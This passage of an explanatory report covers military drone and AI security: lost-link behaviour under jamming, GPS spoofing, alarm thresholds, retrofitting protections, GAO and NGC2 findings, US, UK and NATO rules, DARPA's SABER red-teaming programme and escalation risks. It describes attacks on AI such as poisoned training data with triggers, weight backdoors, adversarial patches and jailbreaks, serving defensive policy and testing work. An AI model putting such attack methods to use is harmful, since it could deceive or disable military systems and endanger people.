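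Designers should run the same attacks against all the checks together and count how many get through, rather than simply multiplying the miss rates of individual checks. If no attack got through in 3,000 independent trials, they could be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below 0.1%, but the trials would show little about attacks they didn't include.

### What should a drone do when it loses its link?

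Since jamming triggers lost-link behaviour, designers should treat it as something an enemy can switch on. HACMS required the aircraft to carry out its "no-communication behavior" when the link failed, but the paper by Cofer and colleagues doesn't prescribe one for every mission. There are four common choices:

| Behaviour | Advantage | How an enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The operators may recover the drone | Jamming ends the mission, and the route may reveal the launch site |
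| Loiter (circle and wait) | The link may come back | The drone is an easy target and uses up its battery |
| Land | The drone can't fly off course | Behind enemy lines, the enemy gets the hardware and perhaps the keys |
| Continue the mission | Jamming doesn't stop it | Nobody can correct an error or call the drone off |

A drone also needs an accurate position to return home. An enemy can jam the control link so that the drone turns back, then spoof its satellite receiver, which is the method the Iranian engineer described in the disputed RQ-170 case.

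The best choice depends on the mission and the stage of the flight. A drone over friendly territory can usually land or return. A reconnaissance drone behind enemy lines might keep taking photographs, while an armed drone there might keep flying but be unable to attack any target that an operator had not approved. A drone could also fly back along its route until the signal returned and then try again. It would need a limit on the number of attempts, or an enemy could keep it flying back and forth until its battery ran out.

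The timer also needs care. Suppose the drone expects a message every second and loses 30% of them at random. With a five-second limit, a 20-minute flight will trigger the lost-link behaviour about twice without any jamming:

1,200 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 2

With a ten-second limit, a false trigger would happen about once in 200 flights. The true rate would probably be higher, because hills and buildings often block several messages in a row. At 25 m/s, the drone would also fly 250 metres before it reacted to a real loss of contact.

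### When strict checks disable the drone

An attacker can easily stop an agent that halts whenever something looks suspicious. In the 5G test described earlier, a wrong clock made the simulated drone refuse its own operator's commands. Cofer and colleagues also warn that an enemy can overwhelm a receiver with messages that look valid, even if the drone rejects every one.

Suppose each of the three position checks raises a false alarm on 1% of flights and misses 10% of attacks, independently. If any single alarm makes the drone reject its satellite position, it will do so needlessly on about 3% of flights. If it requires two alarms, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03%, but the share of attacks it misses rises from 0.1% to

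3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The drone can use different rules for different actions. It could require two alarms before giving up satellite navigation but refuse to release a weapon after only one. An enemy who caused a single alarm could then stop the drone from releasing a weapon but could not stop the whole flight.

An agent should be able to reject an input without abandoning its mission. If a drone's satellite position appears unreliable, the drone can switch to inertial sensors and map matching, with wider safety margins. It can ignore a command with an invalid authentication tag and continue with its existing plan. Switching to a fallback is safe only if the fallback is harder to attack than what it replaces.

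### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It doesn't cover unarmed drones, such as the reconnaissance drone in the first section, or autonomous software for cyber operations.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required that, if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule on lost communications.

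The current definitions preserve part of that rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would count as an autonomous weapon. With some exceptions, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Dropping the explicit rule may therefore have changed little for new designs. War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that such weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

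The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A weapon with no link can't get that input, so it would have to break off.

On interference by unauthorised parties, the directive requires:

- protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the possible consequences;
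- realistic tests against enemies who adapt their methods;
- AI that is resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing;
- monitoring to identify when changes in the design or surroundings call for more testing.

The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. It requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level. It doesn't require partitions, a run-time monitor or any particular lost-link behaviour.

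Monitoring may be hard in practice. The GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The directive may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum's general aims include protecting AI systems from unauthorised interference. The memorandum doesn't itself change the directive's rules on interference or lost communications. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether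 the department has issued the update.

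## Why is security hard to add later, and who requires it from the start?

Partitions, monitors and protected key storage are easiest to include while engineers are still choosing a drone's processor and message formats. Many security specialists therefore argue that armies must design security in from the start. How far this is true depends on the weakness, because a technician can change a default password on a finished drone in a minute, but adding a missing chip requires changing the hardware.

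### Which weaknesses can an army fix after delivery?

Suppose an army discovers that its reconnaissance drones will run any software that somebody loads onto them. An update that checks the signature on each program would not be enough, because an enemy who can replace the drone's software can also replace the checking program with one that always approves. The drone needs secure boot, which its processor must support. Some processors ship with this feature switched off, and a technician may be able to turn it on later. If the processor lacks it, the army has to replace the computing module, which is easy if the module plugs into a socket but much harder if it shares a circuit board with the flight controller.

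Adding a separate security chip solves only part of the problem. The chip can protect the keys, but it doesn't control what the main processor loads, so it may compute authentication tags for an enemy's program just as it does for the original.

Authentication also needs space in each message. Many drones and vehicles connect their motors and sensors with a CAN bus, a shared cable whose original format carries at most 8 bytes of data per message. A 16-byte tag would need two extra messages, which would triple the traffic. If the data take up six bytes, the remaining two have room for a 16-bit tag with 65,536 possible values. An attacker who sent 100 forged messages a second would get one accepted, on average, after

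65,536 / 100 ≈ 655 seconds

or about 11 minutes. Galileo's designers had left 40 bits unused in a part of the navigation message that repeats every two seconds. Its operators later used those bits for OSNMA, the authentication service described earlier, and older receivers simply ignore them.

It is also hard to change a message format that many other systems use. Suppose 40 applications exchange unauthenticated messages, and each vendor has a 95% chance of delivering an authenticated version on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 40 will be ready is

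0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

The army must then either disconnect the applications that don't yet authenticate their messages or keep accepting unauthenticated messages, which an enemy can also send. PX4, for example, still accepts three kinds of unsigned message.

Engineers can sometimes protect an old device by putting a gateway in front of it. The gateway checks and removes the tag on each incoming message, then passes on the rest, so the device needs no changes. When the HACMS engineers retrofitted a helicopter, they similarly used a secured mission computer to shield the older flight computer. However, a gateway adds weight and delay, and it can't protect the cable between itself and the device.

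Records of where training data came from are the hardest thing to add later. Suppose investigators discover that a contractor mislabelled pictures. If the developers know which 5,000 of their 100,000 pictures came from him, they can delete those and retrain the model. Otherwise they have to check all 100,000. At 30 seconds each, this would take one person 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The check would probably still miss a correctly labelled picture that contained a trigger. Once the developers have data they can trust, sending the new model to the drones is easy.

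| Weakness | Possible fix on existing equipment | When replacement is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Default password or ordinary software flaw | New password or software update | Rarely, unless nobody can still update the software |
| No root of trust | Switch on an unused feature of the processor | The processor has no such feature |
| No room for authentication | Spare bits, extra messages or a gateway | The link can't carry the extra data |
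| Interface that other systems depend on | Run old and new versions side by side | The old version has to go before the protection is complete |
| No record of training data | Check the model's outputs against other sensors | The army needs a model it can trust, trained on new data |

Replacing hardware can take decades, as the slow introduction of M-code receivers shows.

### What did the GAO find in weapon systems?

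*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a GAO review covering tests from 2012 to 2017, is the best-known evidence that the Pentagon left security too late. The Pentagon's own testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development, often with fairly simple tools. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems still had default passwords that the testers could look up online.

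These examples show that the weapons were poorly protected, but not that protection is hard to add later, since a default password is easy to change. The review also didn't compare them with similar weapons that had security designed in from the start, so it couldn't measure how much early design would have helped.

When testers returned to one weapon system, they found that only one of 20 known vulnerabilities had been corrected. Officials said they had identified a solution but that it had not been applied because of a contractor's error. Programmes were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months because the systems were so complex. A flaw that is easy to correct in principle may therefore remain in a weapon for a long time.

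In a 2021 follow-up review, the GAO found that the Pentagon was doing more cybersecurity testing. But three of the five weapon programmes the GAO examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor could then deliver an insecure system without breaking its contract, and the government would have to negotiate and probably pay for the missing protection.

Later reviews found related problems. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's policies still omitted several practices that leading technology companies use, including involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. In September 2026 the GAO reviewed 18 large IT business programmes, not weapons programmes. Three had no approved cybersecurity strategy, and six had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline, according to MeriTalk's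 *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*.

A secure design also needs maintenance, because people keep finding flaws in software that seemed sound when delivered. The DOW Inspector General (2026) warned that irregular scanning and slow repairs on the department's networks let weaknesses accumulate, giving intruders more ways to reach sensitive data.

### How serious were the flaws in the NGC2 prototype?

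Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, describes a memo of 5 September 2025 in which Gabriele Chiulli, an Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk". He found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One contained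 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access.

He also suggested a cause, writing that "there seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

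Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said many of the problems had been fixed within days or weeks and he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

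The organisations responsible for the system made these statements, but quick repairs are plausible. Access rules and logs are software, and the Army was changing a prototype before many units depended on it. The repairs would probably have taken much longer if the same flaws had been in the hardware of 10,000 vehicles. But a log that starts in October can't show who opened a file in August, so investigators might have had little evidence if an intruder had already been inside the prototype.

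By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said every application now goes through code scans and risk assessments before entering the operational system, and that scanning continues while it is in use. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated that application. The article doesn't report whether an attacker or an ordinary fault was responsible.

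Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the platform, said taking such a complicated system apart for security scans after assembly "would take forever". Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped NGC2 from the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo, unless they were referring to the version that followed the first prototype.

The tests in the Mojave Desert also showed that security measures must suit the people who use them. Soldiers who find a login too awkward may look for a way around it. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders asked the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks that run in the background.

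### When is it better to field a system first?

In a January 2026 speech, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" in military AI, KJZZ reports. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* similarly presents NGC2 as an example of acting with "speed and acceptable risk".

Ukraine is the best evidence for this view. Its drone makers work closely with the units that use their products, and often change radios and software within weeks as Russian jamming changes. The National Guard also moved from radio to fibre-optic control, as described earlier, in response to experience at the front. A long design process might have produced a well-protected radio link that soldiers no longer wanted.

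Suppose a new drone stays useful for eight months before the enemy finds a way to counter it. If security work delays the drone by four months and the countermeasure still arrives on the same date, the army loses half the drone's useful life. If the enemy starts work on a countermeasure only after seeing the drone, the delay shortens its useful life much less, but the army still has to do without it for four months.

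Quick updates also improve security. If an army releases software every two weeks, a finished fix waits an average of one week for the next release. With yearly releases, the average wait is six months. An army that can update its drones quickly may therefore be better protected than one that began with fewer flaws but rarely corrects them. But the drones must verify that each update is genuine, which again requires signature checks that an enemy can't replace.

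Security also raises the price of each drone, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. Suppose a strike drone costs $500 and full protection would add $50. For $55,000, an army can buy 110 unprotected drones or 100 protected ones. If 30% of the unprotected drones hit their targets, that makes 33 hits, and the protected drones need a 33% hit rate to match it. Better resistance to jamming could easily raise the hit rate that much, but a tamper-resistant key store might not affect it at all.

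This comparison leaves out the harm to other drones if an enemy recovers one that holds a shared key or readable software. A cheap drone doesn't need a tamper-resistant chip if its key works for only one flight, but it still shouldn't store the key to a whole network.

Several retrofits have worked. MAVLink 2 added signatures to a message format that originally had none, and OSNMA added authentication to satellites already in orbit. In both cases, devices without the new feature could keep working. Engineers also secured the existing HACMS helicopter, but they had to rewrite important parts of its software.

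The choice between early security and speed can therefore differ across the parts of a drone system. An airframe that lasts three weeks at the front can be cheap and simple. The message format, the system for issuing keys, the ground station and the training data may outlast dozens of drone designs, so mistakes in them cost more to correct. Recording who supplied each training picture as it arrives takes little time and doesn't delay the drone.

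### What does US law require?

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must include security measures "throughout the life cycle" of each system, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. The Pentagon also had to review its current practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps, risks and recommended changes. It is unclear whether it met either deadline.

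Section 1512 lists seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the file;
- model tampering;
- data leakage;
- prompt injection;
- model extraction, or copying a model by studying its answers;
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions;
- supply chain attacks.

Section 1512's list of seven threats doesn't include data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) states that the section covers it, along with counterfeit parts, but both terms appear in section 1513, so this may be a mix-up between the two sections. The error may matter little in practice, because the list begins with the word "including" and poisoned data could count as a supply chain attack. But a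 policy writer working through the list might give poisoning too little attention. The list also omits false sensor inputs and adversarial patches, although these may threaten a drone more than jailbreaks do.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework and make contractors follow it when they develop, run or store AI for the department. The framework covers training data and model weights as well as code. Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and the strictest requirements give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in development. The law set a June 2026 deadline for a progress report but none for the framework itself.

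The Pentagon is supposed to build section 1513's framework on existing rules where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Phase II of the programme, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments for many contracts where companies had previously been able to assess themselves. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended Phase II and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Contractors must still meet their existing security obligations, but the suspension delays independent checks and makes the framework harder to predict.

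Even a fully certified contractor could deliver an insecure drone, because the certification covers the company's network, not its products. Certification might still help stop an intruder from stealing a perception model or altering training data on the company's computers.

The Pentagon has also issued rules for software, in an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that developers must treat code written by AI as unverified and test it like any other code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Pentagon organisations must check the performance of systems that use AI before deployment and monitor it during use.

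Development teams must also record the models, model versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". This is a step towards keeping the records that are hard to recreate later. But the wording seems aimed at AI tools that write code, so it may not cover the photographs used to train a drone's perception model.

The instruction also makes the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide binding for some AI coding tools. The guide adapts the department's usual security procedures to AI. According to MeriTalk, developers working on the department's proprietary software may now use only AI tools that were built to the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval. The guide is not necessarily binding for the AI on board a drone.

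The same instruction directs the department's organisations to reuse existing software before they write or buy more. Reuse saves time and lets everyone benefit from one team's fix. But a flaw in a popular component can affect many systems at once, so such components deserve more testing than a program with a single user.

### How do UK and NATO requirements compare?

The UK Ministry of Defence adopted its Secure by Design policy in 2023. It makes the people in charge of a project responsible for its cybersecurity throughout its life, instead of relying on an approval near the end of development. A separate internal rulebook, JSP 936 (2024), covers the safety and dependability of military AI. These policies come closer to designing security in from the start than section 1512 does, but they are ministry rules, not an act of Parliament.

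War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for stronger measures, including mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. It also describes an August 2026 agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The data should help British models recognise real targets, but British developers will depend on Ukrainian records of who filmed and labelled the images.

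The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a framework for describing attacks on machine learning. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* presents it as a common language for people who assess threats, so it is guidance that drone makers don't have to follow.

NATO leaves most decisions about buying and testing weapons to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy commits them to six principles. One, reliability, includes testing the security and robustness of AI throughout its life cycle. The strategy doesn't set a pass mark or specify which attacks a drone must withstand, so two members could run very different tests and both claim to follow it.

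Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers machine learning more vulnerable to attack than traditional software, partly because developers work quickly and use many open-source components. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with the office of NATO's chief scientist, argues that military AI's vulnerabilities aren't fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be worse. If so, governments could mostly extend their existing cybersecurity rules. Those rules would cover stolen keys and altered files, but an ordinary code review can't find a backdoor in a model's weights or predict which printed patterns will cause it to make errors.

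### How does the Pentagon test AI security?

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions. *SABER* explains that researchers have mostly tested poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft in simulations or tightly controlled surroundings, and that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. In the argument about speed, an optimist can point out that the attacks may fail on a battlefield, and a sceptic can reply that armies are fielding AI without knowing whether the attacks would work.

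According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme lasts 24 months and has four stages. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* gives the details:

1. Over four months, officials plan the programme and its experiments.
2. Over nine months, the red team takes part in four exercises against self-driving ground vehicles and improves its methods between tests.
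3. The team repeats the process with drones.
4. Staff review the results and write down the tactics and procedures that worked.

The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data supply or the communication links. This is a good reason to test a whole vehicle. For example, if a patch deceives the camera, the radar might correct the error, or jamming might first disable the check that would have caught the error.

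DARPA's programme page gives no results. The deadline for proposals was 6 May 2025, so a 24-month programme could not finish before May 2027. Even a good result would need careful reading. If each exercise counted as one independent attempt and the red team failed in all four, its true success rate could still be as high as about 53% (with 95% confidence), since

(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

The team therefore needs many attempts in each exercise, under varied conditions. Congress has also made such testing harder to cut. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 of the same defence act bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification.

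The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reviews "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. The GAO surveyed officials in ten parts of the department about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six reported that they had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

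The GAO didn't attack any of the systems, so a system might still be easy to deceive even if its project's survey answers were good. The GAO warned that the ten projects it surveyed can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The survey took place between June and August 2025, before most of the new US rules existed.

The review does show that the Pentagon has few people to oversee its principles. By February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of ten authorised posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the organisations surveyed said more collaboration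 could have helped solve problems they faced during that time. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

### Could attacks on military AI cause escalation?

If an army can't tell whether its AI has malfunctioned or been attacked, it may retaliate against an enemy that didn't attack it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office published on 29 September, examines how such attacks could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

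RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises an analysis of five scenarios, which found that AI that merely seems vulnerable can make a country's defences less credible to enemies and allies. Attacks on AI may also give the attacking side an advantage. Because the tools are becoming easier to obtain, armed groups as well as states could use them, which makes it harder to identify the attacker.

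A simple calculation shows why malfunctions are dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a surveillance system fails by itself on 1% of days, and an attack would always make it fail. If officials think there is a chance p of an attack on a given day, then after a failure they should estimate the chance that an attack caused it as

p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.01)

On a quiet day, with p at 1%, the probability that the failure is an attack is about 50%. If tension leads them to raise p to 10%, that probability rises to 92%, although the failure looks the same. If they have overestimated the threat and p is still 1%, they will be 92% sure of an attack when the probability is only about 50%.

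The near-boarding of the Chinese ship, described earlier, showed that an AI error can bring armed forces close to a confrontation without any known attacker. RAND also warns that an attack meant to disrupt conventional operations could accidentally affect nuclear command, because some communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear units. The side under attack might then fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

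These findings come from scenarios, not actual attacks, so they can't show how often such mistakes would happen. The Atlantic Council's study treats AI itself as less of a concern, arguing that damage on the ground will still determine whether a conflict escalates, even when the weapon uses AI. But it, too, argues that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for error and miscalculation.

RAND recommends stronger systems, recovery plans, fallback options and channels for rivals to talk during an incident. It also wants governments to investigate serious attacks. Investigators need records of what the sensors reported, which version of the model was running and who had access to it. Engineers have to build that logging into the system before an attack, and protect the logs so intruders can't erase them.
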